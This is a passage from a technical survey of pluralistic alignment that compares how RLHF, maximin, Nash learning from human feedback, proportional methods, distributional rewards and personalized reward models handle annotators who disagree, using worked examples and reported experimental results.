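Suppose one type gains 2 from having A instead of B and an equally large type loses 1. In panels with one annotator of each type, both choose A 23.7% of the time and both choose B 8.7% of the time. The ratio is 2.72, or exp(1), so the two gaps sum to 1 and their average is 0.5. The other 68% of panels split, and the method discards them. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss function of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard every split panel.

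Dropping contested pairs distorted the result when the labels were anonymous, but it is therefore correct when each panel includes every type and annotators choose with BT noise. If the two types always choose according to their opposing preferences between A and B, they never agree, and the developer learns nothing about that pair.

A test on Llama-3-8B used artificial annotators who liked long, short or medium-length text. Learning from unanimous panels raised agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. The researchers redrew each panel's votes until they were unanimous, so the test didn't account for the data lost by discarding split panels. As a practical alternative, they suggest training a reward model for each type of annotator, averaging the scores and using the average to relabel the data. This uses every label but requires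 enough data to model each type.

Best-of-three questions can distinguish populations that pairwise win rates can't. In the earlier example, both groups had win rates of 50% for every pair, but when asked to pick the best of A, B and C, one group never chooses A and the other chooses it half the time. According to Halpern and colleagues, one can learn essentially everything about the distribution of utilities from such questions, again under assumptions about its structure.

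Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, let annotators divide 100% among the possible answers. Given three answers, someone who slightly prefers the first might assign 40%, 35% and 25%, while someone who strongly prefers it might assign 90%, 5% and 5%. Everyone has the same total, so nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers overall. However, this also hides some differences in stakes, because someone with a lot to lose has the same 100 percentage points as everyone else.

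### Training for several groups at once

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) turned maximin into a training method in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They proved that a single reward model can't represent diverse preferences adequately, and replaced it with several. The developer doesn't need to know the groups in advance. The expectation-maximisation algorithm estimates which reward model best explains each annotator's labels, refits each model to the labels assigned to it, and repeats both steps. The developer then trains one policy to maximise the lowest average reward it receives from any of the models.

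Chakraborty and colleagues reported that this worked on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B when preferences were diverse. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the experiments matter mainly as the first demonstration of the approach. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine preferences with less computation, notes that balancing competing objectives makes the training unstable and that fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation. The reward scores also have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores fits its labels equally well, but that group may then never count as the worst-off. A developer who uses the method therefore has to choose a common scale for the reward models, and that choice can determine which group is protected.

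Park and colleagues separate learning people's rewards from combining them. Each person's reward is the product of features that everyone shares and a short list of personal weights, so a new annotator needs to supply only enough labels to estimate the weights. If annotators can't supply that many, the developer can group similar people and fit one set of weights per group, which gives each model more data but represents individuals less accurately. A developer who wants a single policy then combines the rewards with a rule from a family that meets six axioms from social choice theory. Unlike with MaxMin-RLHF, the developer can choose the welfare goal after learning the rewards, and so can compare several goals on the same data.

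Some services have information about each user, for example from account settings. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses such information to give different groups different mixtures of responses. If the chatbot could tell the two camps in the second population apart, it could write A for one and B for the other, raising the average from 0.60 to 0.72. However, real groups overlap, and a user who belongs to several can receive only one response. Ten overlapping groups can form more than a thousand combinations, too many to train for separately.

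Their algorithm keeps a mixture of responses for each group, combines the mixtures that apply to a user, and updates them from that user's single comparison. It guarantees that all groups simultaneously have a distortion, measured against the best fixed mixture for each group, no worse than the general bound. If almost all members of a group share a favourite response that the penalty allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. The number of users required grows slowly with the number of groups and is inversely proportional to a group's size, so the guarantee for a group with 1% of users requires a hundred times as many participants as for a group that includes everyone.

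In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under the method, compared with 1.28 under NLHF. Even the method that ignores groups had far less distortion than worst-case theory allows. Coffee is an easy case because one person's cup has no effect on anyone else. The researchers also simulated the comparisons from the ratings.

Ding and colleagues apply a welfare function at an earlier stage, when the developer decides whose preferences to ask about. An AI model predicts most of the labels from a profile of each person, and people check a limited number. For each person, utility here means how accurately the training labels reflect their preferences, not how much they like the finished model. The algorithm keeps choosing the comparison with the highest value of

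expected gain in accuracy × weight × (current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

At ρ = −5, a person whose current accuracy is 0.5 gets nearly five times the priority of someone at 0.8, all else equal. With correct labels for 20% of comparisons, the trained policies recovered 75–86% of the difference in predictive accuracy between using only AI-generated labels and using only correct ones. The profiles and preferences were synthetic, so the result still needs to be tested with real people, but it shows that a welfare goal can guide spending on data before any policy exists.

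In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that the developer already knows how much each person values each feature of a decision. They define a model's "impact" as how much of each feature its choices deliver on average, compared with choosing at random. Multiplying a person's values by the impact gives that person's welfare. Any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable, which makes it practical to search for the highest average welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose. Maximin is the special case that protects the worst-off person as far as possible.

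Such a limit lets the developer choose a compromise between maximizing average utility and maximin. In the second population on the career question, requiring a utility of at least 0.1 for the smaller group produces a policy that writes A two thirds of the time. Its average utility is 0.46, compared with 0.60 without the requirement and 0.25 under maximin.

### When protection becomes a veto

Maximin ignores the size of the worst-off group. Suppose the smaller group in the second population shrinks from 40% to 1%. Always writing A would give an average utility of 0.99, but maximin still has the policy write A only 17% of the time, which leaves everyone at 0.25. Compared with always writing A, 99 of every 100 people lose 0.75 each so that one can gain 0.25. The Nash goal takes group size into account and has the policy write A 99% of the time.

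The veto can also benefit a group that isn't disadvantaged. If the developer measures gains and losses relative to an answer that omits the Pell Grant, maximin would leave the grant out, because mentioning it makes high-income customers slightly worse off. If the developer measures people's overall circumstances instead, maximin includes the grant, because low-income students start out worse off. Anyone who adopts maximin to protect a disadvantaged group should check which calculation the training code performs.

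Inferring groups from labels brings two further risks. The first is that careless annotators who answer at random can end up with their own reward model, which gives all responses nearly the same score. If that score is below every other group's, the lowest reward is the same whatever the policy does. Policies then differ only in their penalty, and training leaves the base model unchanged. The second risk is that a real minority is assigned to a larger group, where maximin doesn't protect it. A retest helps with the first problem, because random answers don't repeat. For the second, the developer needs information besides the labels to know which groups to look for.

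One defence of maximin is that it gives the protected group a compromise. In the second population, the smaller group would prefer B every time but gets it five times in six. Ignoring the sizes of the groups is also right for some harms. Most people would not accept a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to a rare group of patients just because the same answers are slightly more convenient for everyone else.

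Replacing maximin with a guaranteed minimum weakens the smaller group's veto but doesn't remove it. If that group makes up 1% and must receive 0.1, the policy again writes A only two thirds of the time, and the average falls from 0.99 to 0.69. A developer should therefore reserve guaranteed minimums for harms that are unacceptable however few people suffer them. For ordinary differences in what people want, the Nash goal or a weighted average protects smaller groups while still accounting for group size.

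## Training directly on pairwise preferences

A reward model can't represent some patterns of disagreement, whatever rule or welfare goal the developer chooses. Suppose the career question goes to a different set of annotators, and 40% rank A over B over C, 35% rank B over C over A, and 25% rank C over A over B. Each annotator is consistent, but the majorities form a Condorcet cycle: 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. To match all three majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible.

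Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no two responses tie, some set of scores agrees with every majority unless the majority preferences contain a cycle. In the example, pooling the labels puts B first, with a Borda score of 0.55 against 0.525 for A and 0.425 for C, although nearly two thirds of annotators prefer A to B. Merging the labels by majority vote instead gives each response one win and therefore the same score, so small, arbitrary differences in training decide which answer users see.

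Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF; Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a random annotator prefers the first. The developer trains it on ordinary pairwise labels. Because it doesn't assign each response a single score, it can represent the win rates of 65%, 75% and 60% together. Munos and colleagues add that, with enough data, these win rates don't depend on how often the developer sampled each response, whereas Borda scores do.

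### The maximal lottery

Without scores, the developer needs another way to say which policy is best. NLHF starts from the majority margin, which is the lead that one response has over another:

M(A, B) = P(A over B) − P(B over A)

Maximal lotteries can be defined by a game in which two players each assign a probability to every response, then draw one response according to those probabilities. The first player's payoff is the margin of their response over the opponent's. A maximal lottery is a choice of probabilities whose expected payoff is at least zero whatever probabilities the opponent chooses. At least one always exists. To verify that a lottery is maximal, it is enough to test it against each single response, because its expected margin against a mixture is a weighted average of those results.

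In the running example, A leads both B and C by 0.2. A lottery that selects A with probability a has an expected margin of −0.2 × (1 − a) against A. This is negative unless a is 1, so the maximal lottery always selects A, the Condorcet winner.

In the cycle, A leads B by 0.3, B leads C by 0.5 and C leads A by 0.2. The maximal lottery selects A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The table shows how much each draw contributes to the lottery's expected margin.

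| Opponent always writes | When the lottery draws A | When it draws B | When it draws C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.06 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0 | 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.10 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

No single response beats the lottery, so no mixture of responses does either. When three responses form a cycle, each one's share of the lottery is proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets half because B beats C by 0.5, which is half the sum of the three margins. B gets the smallest share, even though 35% of annotators rank it first, because the margin between A and C is the smallest.

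Because of this pattern, moving a response up in annotators' rankings can lower its chances in the lottery. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that maximal lotteries lack monotonicity, the property that rules this out. Suppose 35% of annotators rank A over B over C, 30% B over C over A, 25% C over A over B, and 10% C over B over A. The lottery gives A and B 37.5% each and C 25%. If the last group moves A above B while keeping C first, A's share falls to 30% and C's rises to 40%.

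Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties, the lottery mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner, and that it then mixes at least three. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, even when other responses form a cycle. In one of their examples, three responses beat each other in a cycle, but the lottery always picks a fourth that beats all three.

### Self-play and the pull of the base model

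A language model can write too many different responses to list all their margins, so developers approximate the lottery by self-play. At each step, the policy and an opponent each write a response to the same prompt, and the preference model estimates the chance that annotators would prefer the policy's response. Training adjusts this estimate for how far the policy has moved from the base model, then makes the response more likely if the result is above one half and less likely if it is below. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that without this adjustment the ideal solution is the maximal lottery, as long as indifferent annotators choose at random.

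The simplest opponent is a copy of the current policy, but when preferences form a cycle, training against that copy can keep moving around the cycle without settling. When the policy mostly writes A, the best reply is C. The best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A again. The average of all the policies during training can settle at the lottery even if the latest one doesn't, but using that average would mean storing and running many copies of a large model.

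Munos and colleagues avoid this with a method called Nash-MD, in which the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the base model:

opponent probability ∝ (current probability)^(1 − m) × (base probability)^m

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes m as a trade-off between pure self-play (m = 0) and a fixed opponent (m = 1). Munos and colleagues proved that the latest policy approaches the solution at a rate of one over the number of steps. Their proof assumes that training can set each response's probability separately, which a neural network cannot do.

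The full objective includes a penalty for each player:

P(policy over opponent) − (1/β) × KL(policy, base model) + (1/β) × KL(opponent, base model)

This game has exactly one solution, in which each response has a probability proportional to

base probability × exp(β × chance of beating the policy)

The penalty can change which response wins. If the base model generates the three responses with equal probability, the solution for the running example is as follows.

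| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 37% | 27% |
| 10 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

B is slightly ahead of A until β reaches about 2.3. If the policy writes C with probability c, then A's chance of beating the policy exceeds B's by 0.1 − 0.5c, which is negative while c is above 20%. The same threshold decided whether B had the higher Borda score. A strong penalty keeps muddled answers in the policy's output, and B gains from beating them. A developer who adopts NLHF to respect majorities therefore has to check that the penalty is weak enough. (These values of β aren't comparable with those for RLHF, because chances of winning lie between 0 and 1 while rewards can spread much further.)

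### The best worst case for average utility

NLHF matches the lower bound on distortion from Gölz and colleagues, so no method that sees one comparison per annotator can guarantee a better worst case. To prove this, they bounded the logistic curve with straight lines. Suppose a person values the lottery's response at s and the best available response at t, both between 0 and 1. If the person's choices follow the BT model, the chance that they prefer the lottery's response is at most

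½ + (η/4) × s − (σ(η) − ½) × t

where η/4 is the steepest slope of the curve. Averaged over everyone, the chance must be at least ½, because nothing beats the lottery. So

(η/4) × average utility of the lottery ≥ (σ(η) − ½) × average utility of the best response

At η = 5 the two factors are 1.25 and 0.493, so the lottery achieves at least 39% of the best achievable average. The argument doesn't work for RLHF, because the response with the highest Borda score can lose a direct comparison with the best one. The guarantee for NLHF also holds with the penalty, for any base model and any way of sampling pairs, as long as the policy is compared with the best one that stays equally close to the base model.

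A worst-case guarantee is a poor guide to how a method performs in ordinary cases. In the population where the larger group values A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the smaller group values A at 0 and B at 1, about 53% of choices between A and B favour A at η = 20. NLHF without a penalty therefore always produces A, which gives an average utility of 0.60 and leaves the smaller group with zero. Standard RLHF has a weaker worst-case bound, but it picks B, for an average of 0.94. The NLHF result is still within its guarantee, which at η = 20 is only a tenth of the best average utility.

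The guarantee also does not protect minorities, because it concerns only the average. Halpern and colleagues point out that exact copies of a response leave the lottery unaffected, but approximate copies can change it, however close they are. If 51% of annotators prefer a paraphrase of A to the original, and the paraphrase does as well as A against B and C, it takes all of A's probability. Users would hardly notice that change, since the advice is the same. Near-copies are a bigger problem when two different kinds of answer are almost tied, because a tiny difference in wording can then decide between them.

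### Results from trained models

Munos and colleagues tested NLHF on summarising online posts. They trained twelve versions, which differed mainly in the opponent each was trained against, and used Google's language model PaLM 2 Large to compare the versions' summaries with those of an RLHF baseline.

| Opponent during training | How often the judge preferred NLHF to RLHF |
|---|---|
| Copy of the current policy (m = 0) | 48.9% |
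| Blend with m = 0.125 | 59.8% |
| Blend with m = 0.375 | 56.1% |
| Blend with m = 0.75 | 28.4% |
| Fixed starting model (m = 1) | 14.8% |

The best result is the highest of twelve versions, only five of which beat the baseline. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fair, since the two methods used different learned preference models and nobody tuned the settings carefully. They wanted to show that the method runs on a language model. The table is more useful for comparing training opponents. A fixed opponent was the easiest to maintain, but training against it produced poor results. Scores from a single AI judge also can't show whether the method better served people who disagreed with one another.

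*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tests disagreement directly, but on a toy problem. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, for its favourite colour among red, green and blue, and trained it on 2,048 simulated comparisons. In one simulated population, 60% ranked blue first, but red had the higher Borda score. RLHF learned to answer red nearly always, while self-play learned to answer blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, RLHF switched to blue and self-play stayed the same. In a population with an even three-way cycle, self-play gave each colour about a third of the time, whereas RLHF settled on green, even though all three colours had equal support. These results confirm that self-play can find the maximal lottery when there are three one-word answers and plentiful labels.

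Kim and colleagues compared the methods using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People ranked RLHF's recommendations above a randomly chosen film 77.8% of the time and NLHF's 77.1% of the time. The measure favours RLHF, because a film's win rate against a random alternative is its Borda score. Even so, the small gap suggests the choice of method mattered little for average popularity here.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends NLHF from text to diffusion models, which generate images. Its training rule penalizes the policy both for moving away from the base model and for moving too far from its own previous version, since jumping straight to the best reply can make training unstable.

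NLHF can also require more evaluations than a reward model. Scoring eight responses takes eight evaluations with a reward model, but comparing every pair takes 28 with a preference model. Self-play reduces this number by comparing only the responses it draws, but it requires generating an opponent's response as well as the policy's.

### How often majorities form a cycle

If majority preferences over a set of responses contain no cycle, a reward model fitted to accurate majority labels ranks the Condorcet winner first, so the developer can get the same answer as NLHF without solving a game. The case for using NLHF therefore depends partly on how common cycles are.

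Liu and colleagues proved that a cycle is almost certain among many responses under two standard models of random rankings. For three responses, the chance is about 6% in their simulation, which treats every way of dividing a population among the six possible rankings as equally likely. Neither result comes from preference data. Annotators tend to agree that some responses are bad, and a cycle among responses that lose to a better one does not affect the lottery.

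Two other studies find cycles in data related to language models, but neither measures how often people's votes produce them. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test. Its "voters" are performance measures such as accuracy, running time and output length, and its "candidates" are language models. The search tried every set of three measures, which gave it many chances to find a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built test sets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples from a well-known preference dataset by changing the criterion between comparisons. For example, it might compare A with B on honesty, B with C on helpfulness, and A with C on honesty. These sets are a good test of whether a model can represent a cycle, and they show how unclear instructions could create one, but they don't measure how many occur naturally.

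A developer can measure how often cycles occur on their own prompts. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, any cycle contains a cycle of three, so it is enough to sample groups of three responses and collect votes on each pair. Each pair needs many votes, because small panels create false cycles. Distinguishing a 55–45 split from an even one with reasonable confidence takes about 400 labels per pair, which gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Checking 50 groups of three this way would need 60,000 labels, so it makes sense to start with a few dozen votes per pair and add more only where a cycle seems possible.

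### Leaving a contested answer to chance

In the cycle, whichever answer the chatbot always gives, a majority of annotators would prefer another. If it always wrote A, for example, 60% would prefer C. The lottery avoids this problem because no alternative has a majority over it on average. But it only ties with each of the three responses, so it doesn't make people happier in any obvious sense.

Whether a developer should accept random answers depends on the question. Variety does little harm in creative writing. It is more worrying for the career question, because two people in the same position could ask it and only one be told to resign, without either knowing that the difference was due to chance.

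Randomising also works badly for refusals, because users can ask again. Suppose annotators' views on a risky request form a cycle, and the lottery refuses 70% of the time. A user who asks five times then has an 83% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.7⁵).

Deployment can unintentionally remove the randomness, because many applications set a model to choose its most likely words every time, which makes the output nearly fixed. In the cycle, the model could then always write A, even though C beats A by 60 to 40. A developer who relies on a lottery must control how the deployed model samples its answers or lose the guarantee.

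Mixing, which Liu and colleagues present as a way to preserve minority preferences, does so only in a cycle. On the original career question, the 40% who prefer B never get it, just as under a simple majority vote. The protection can also vanish abruptly. If 10% of annotators in the cycle switched from C over A over B to A over C over B, C's lead over A would disappear. The lottery would produce C nearly 38% of the time just before that point and never just after it. When a cycle appears, it may therefore be better to return to the written rules, or to have the chatbot ask what kind of help the user wants, than to choose at random.

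### Answers in proportion to opinion

Kim and colleagues object to how RLHF and NLHF treat near-ties. If people split 51–49 between two responses, either method without a penalty always produces the majority's choice, and a two-point shift reverses the result. They propose population-proportional alignment, in which each response's probability reflects the share of people who rank it first.

The purest version is random dictatorship, which picks an annotator at random and writes that person's favourite. On the original career question it writes A 60% of the time and B 40%. Win rates alone don't reveal first choices, so Kim and colleagues use the limits that win rates place on them. If only 40% of annotators prefer B to A, then at most 40% can rank B first. So each response's lowest win rate is an upper limit on its share of first choices, and the method makes the probabilities proportional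 to these limits:

| | Lowest win rate of A | Of B | Of C | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original career question | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | A 60%, B 40% |
| Cycle | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | A 40%, B 35%, C 25% |

The result matches the true shares exactly in both examples, but this isn't always the case. If half the annotators rank B over A over C and the other half rank C over A over B, every win rate is 50% and the method produces each response a third of the time, although nobody ranks A first. Kim and colleagues prove that with M possible responses, no method based on win rates can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share.

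Proportionality also conflicts with Condorcet consistency. On the career question, proportionality gives B a probability of 40%, while Condorcet consistency gives it zero. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually shifts probability towards the response whose lowest win rate against any other response is highest. When the setting is zero, the policy is the one in the table. At very high values, the policy always produces the Condorcet winner if there is one.

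In the film experiment, every film received at least 49% of its proportional share under the method, against 0% for the worst-served film under RLHF and NLHF. But the method's win rate against a random film was 59.9%, compared with about 78% for RLHF. Results were less clear on Qwen2.5-3B, another small language model. In a simulated choice among ten colours, the worst-served group got only 9% of its share, and the method's win rate against the untrained model was 62%, compared with 86% for DPO. On more realistic prompts that varied the level of expertise, the worst-served group got 14% of its share, about the same as under DPO (13%). GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons on those prompts and sorted the answers into groups, so its errors affect these results. Training took about as much computation as RLHF and more than DPO. Kim and colleagues regard measuring proportionality in language models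 as an open problem.

On the career question, a proportional policy has the same drawback as matching vote shares. Unless the chatbot knows who is asking, fewer users get the response they prefer than if it always wrote A. The method also counts only first choices, so it ignores how much people dislike the alternatives. If 5% of annotators want detailed answers to dangerous requests, a strictly proportional policy would give them one time in twenty. A developer would have to rule out unacceptable responses before dividing the remaining probability among the groups.

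## Keeping more than one view in the model

A developer has to pick a single winner for the career question only if every user must get the same answer. The developer can instead train a system that keeps track of the disagreement and decide later what each user sees. There are four main ways to do this.

| Approach | What training produces | Data needed | What users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional reward | A range of scores for each response | Pairwise labels, ideally several per pair | Usually one answer, with divisive prompts handled separately |
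| Reward ensemble | A few reward models, each with a weight | Vote shares for each pair, but no annotator identifiers | Several answers, or one from a chosen or random member |
| Personal rewards | Shared features and a short profile of each person | Several labels from each identified person | An answer fitted to them |
| Preference matching | One ordinary reward and a policy that varies its answers | Ordinary pairwise labels | Different answers on different occasions |

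### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. One version gives each response a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and predicts

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shaped function much like the logistic. Another version assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of evenly spaced scores. Both train on ordinary pairwise labels. The spread stands for hidden context, so it doesn't disappear as the data grows.

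Bell curves can fit the career question, which no set of Bradley-Terry scores can do. If A has a mean of 2.53 and a standard deviation of 10, and B and C have means of 0.1 and −0.1 and standard deviations of 0.05, the model predicts that A beats each of the others 60% of the time and B beats C more than 99% of the time. A's large spread shows that A is the response that divides people, but it doesn't show who likes A, or whether annotators belong to fixed camps or change their minds from day to day.

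To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues compute

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within responses)

which is near 1 when the text of a response explains almost all of the variation in its score. On the career question it is about 0.04. They tested the measure on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, without telling the model which standard lay behind each label. With bell curves, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. With fixed scores the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. So both versions detected the conflict, but 0.53 meant mixed standards in one and a single standard in the other. A developer can use r² to compare datasets under the same model, not to decide whether one dataset passes a fixed threshold.

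The spread can also change which response scores higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the 1st percentile of its range instead of the mean, which penalises responses that look good by one standard and terrible by another. With this change, the fixed-score model scored the harmful response higher in 13% of pairs on the jailbreak prompts, down from 32%, while its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%. The standard model scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs and was 68% accurate on helpfulness.

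This kind of caution suits jailbreaks, where the low scores reflect real danger, but it is harder to defend on the career question. Under the bell curves above, the 1st percentile is about −20.7 for A, −0.02 for B and −0.22 for C, which gives the order B, C, A. This is the smaller camp's ranking, and it puts a muddled answer above one that 60% of annotators prefer. Any percentile below about the 40th gives the same order. A developer who adopts risk aversion for safety should therefore restrict it to prompts where safety is at stake.

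Zhang and colleagues improved the method by using more of what annotators said. Their version of the bell-curve model learns from ties and from the difference between slight and significant preferences. It also accounts for annotators' tendency to judge similar responses alike. A second model predicts how many annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5, and treats the response as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

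They used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well each model spotted pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. AUROC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen pair with strong disagreement as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model with a single score | 0.494 | 0.489 |
| Bell curves, original DPL training | 0.549 | 0.573 |
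| Bell curves, new training | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicted ratings | – | 0.648 |

The reported gain of 0.16 on HelpSteer2 is the difference between 0.648 and 0.489, and the gain on MultiPref is 0.12. Even the best model orders a divided and an undivided pair wrongly about a third of the time. One of the single-score models scored 0.400 on MultiPref because it tended to give larger score gaps to divided pairs. Treating larger gaps as a sign of disagreement would have scored 0.600, close to the best distributional result. The new models predicted individual preferences as well as ordinary models did, with 66% accuracy on MultiPref, compared with 53% for the original DPL training.

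These models are good enough to help a developer choose which prompts to examine. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts the model rated most divisive. For 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and eight of the prompts were underspecified. Finding prompts this way costs less than buying several labels for every example, but the developer still has to decide how the chatbot should respond to them.

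### A few rewards that match the votes

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small ensemble of reward models with weights that add up to 1. Each model has its own consistent ranking of responses. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the models that rank one response higher have a combined weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer that response.

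Two members are enough for the career question. One ranks A over B over C and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks B over C over A and has a weight of 0.4. Adding up the weights gives

P(A over B) = 0.6

P(A over C) = 0.6

P(B over C) = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0

which are the true win rates. The developer needs vote shares to train such an ensemble, so each pair needs several labels, but nobody has to record who gave them.

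Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble of on the order of 1/ε reward models can bring the average squared error in the predicted win rates down to ε, however many annotators there are. In a simple version of the argument, each of k randomly chosen annotators gets an equally weighted reward model, and the expected squared error is at most 1/(4k), as in an opinion poll. With 25 models, that bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is much harder. Even for a single prompt with known win rates, no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable is actually easy.

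The researchers build the ensemble one member at a time. They fit the first reward model to the vote shares, fit the next to the remaining error, readjust all the weights, and repeat. Starting from a small Llama model, they tested ensembles of up to eight members on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Two to four members were enough to beat the best possible single reward on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at around six. The members also ranked responses differently from one another, though less so on the dataset of text summaries.

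The benchmark they beat is a hypothetical reward that identifies the majority's choice on every new pair. That makes it hard to beat, but it is also treated as predicting a unanimous vote each time, which makes it easier. On the career question, such a reward has an average squared error of 0.107, compared with 0.031 for the ordinary BT fit, which also uses a single score, and zero for the ensemble. Treating the predictions as unanimous makes sense if the developer plans to optimise the policy hard, because the policy then depends only on the order of the scores. Halpern and colleagues didn't train full policies, though. As a stand-in, they used each reward model to pick from 100 sampled responses.

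A calibrated ensemble can include members with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues therefore measure how often each member disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, and prove that removing the worst outliers does limited damage to calibration. A member counts as an outlier only if it disagrees at least twice as often as the best possible reward. On the career question, the members disagree with a random annotator on 27% and 40% of comparisons, so both stay. Because this test measures unpopularity rather than harm, it could remove a member that represents an unusual taste in poetry and keep one that favours popular but dangerous advice.

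The more serious limitation comes from leaving out annotators' identities. Suppose 60% of people want A on the career question, 60% want short answers to another question, and the two preferences are unrelated. An ensemble is perfectly calibrated if one member (weight 0.6) favours A and short answers and the other (weight 0.4) favours B and long answers. But only 52% of people match either member on both questions. If the chatbot assigned users to members by their view on career advice, it would often get the length wrong. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many different populations can produce the same vote shares, so the members needn't correspond to real groups. They also warn that matching votes on pairs doesn't guarantee matching people's first choices among three or more responses.

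### Learning what one person wants

Personalized reward models use identifiers to link each person's judgments across prompts. Training a separate model for each person would take far too many labels, so these methods train most of the model on everyone's labels and represent each person with a few numbers.

In variational preference learning (VPL), introduced by Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, one network reads a handful of a person's labels and estimates a short list of numbers, z, that summarises their preferences. The reward model then scores each response given z. Training maximises

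log probability of the person's labels given z − KL(estimated distribution of z, prior)

so when someone has given few labels, the estimate stays close to a prior that is the same for everybody. The method doesn't ask for age, income or any other background information. The policy can take z as an input too, which lets one model serve many people.

The estimate improves fastest if the developer asks questions that the camps answer differently. Comparing B with C doesn't help identify a user's camp, because everyone gives the same answer. Suppose people choose between A and B according to their camp 90% of the time. If a new user picks B, the chance that they belong to the smaller camp rises from 40% to 86%, and a second, independent answer pointing to the same camp raises it to 98%. Poddar and colleagues use the uncertainty in z to select informative comparisons automatically.

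VPL reportedly predicts preferences 10–25% more accurately than earlier methods, including DPL, on language datasets. Zhang and colleagues point out that this line of work relied on simulated disagreements, whose features and frequencies the researchers chose. Real people's preferences may not divide into such clear groups.

*LoRe* (2025) uses a simpler structure. It learns a small set of basic reward functions and gives each person a weight on each of them:

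personal reward = weight 1 × reward 1 + weight 2 × reward 2 + …

The method estimates each person's weights separately, so nobody has to decide for everyone how to weigh directness against respect for the user's own judgment.

Predicting people's choices is harder when they weren't in the training data. *LoRe* split the participants in the PRISM feedback dataset into 643 for training and 643 for testing, with fewer than four examples each on average. VPL did well on people it had trained on but much worse on new ones. With so many people, both VPL and PAL, a method based on clusters of similar users, struggled to compete with *LoRe*, and neither improved much when new users supplied more examples. *LoRe*'s accuracy on new users rose steadily with the number of examples, both in PRISM and in the other datasets, one of which had 50 examples per new user. *LoRe*'s developers ran the comparison,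 so an independent test would be useful.

It is still uncertain how many labels a new user must supply. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites a finding that ten comparisons are enough to estimate the weights in a model of this type. That is practical for someone who uses a chatbot every day, but it is more than twice what the average new user in the PRISM test supplied. Freedman also notes that *LoRe* doesn't allow negative weights, so it can represent a person who ignores a basic reward but not one who dislikes what it measures. She relaxes this restriction because some people object to qualities that others want.

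### Choosing what the user sees

A set of rewards doesn't determine how a chatbot behaves. Freedman summarises three goals from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024). Under Overton pluralism, the system covers the full range of reasonable views. Under steerable pluralism, users or operators can adjust the values it expresses. Under distributional pluralism, it reproduces the spread of opinion in a population.

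For the Overton goal, the chatbot could show A and B side by side, or write one reply that includes both a recommendation and the case for waiting. This works well for advice and brainstorming, though it makes the answer longer. It doesn't work when the chatbot has to act, because it can't both send an email and not send it. Somebody also has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

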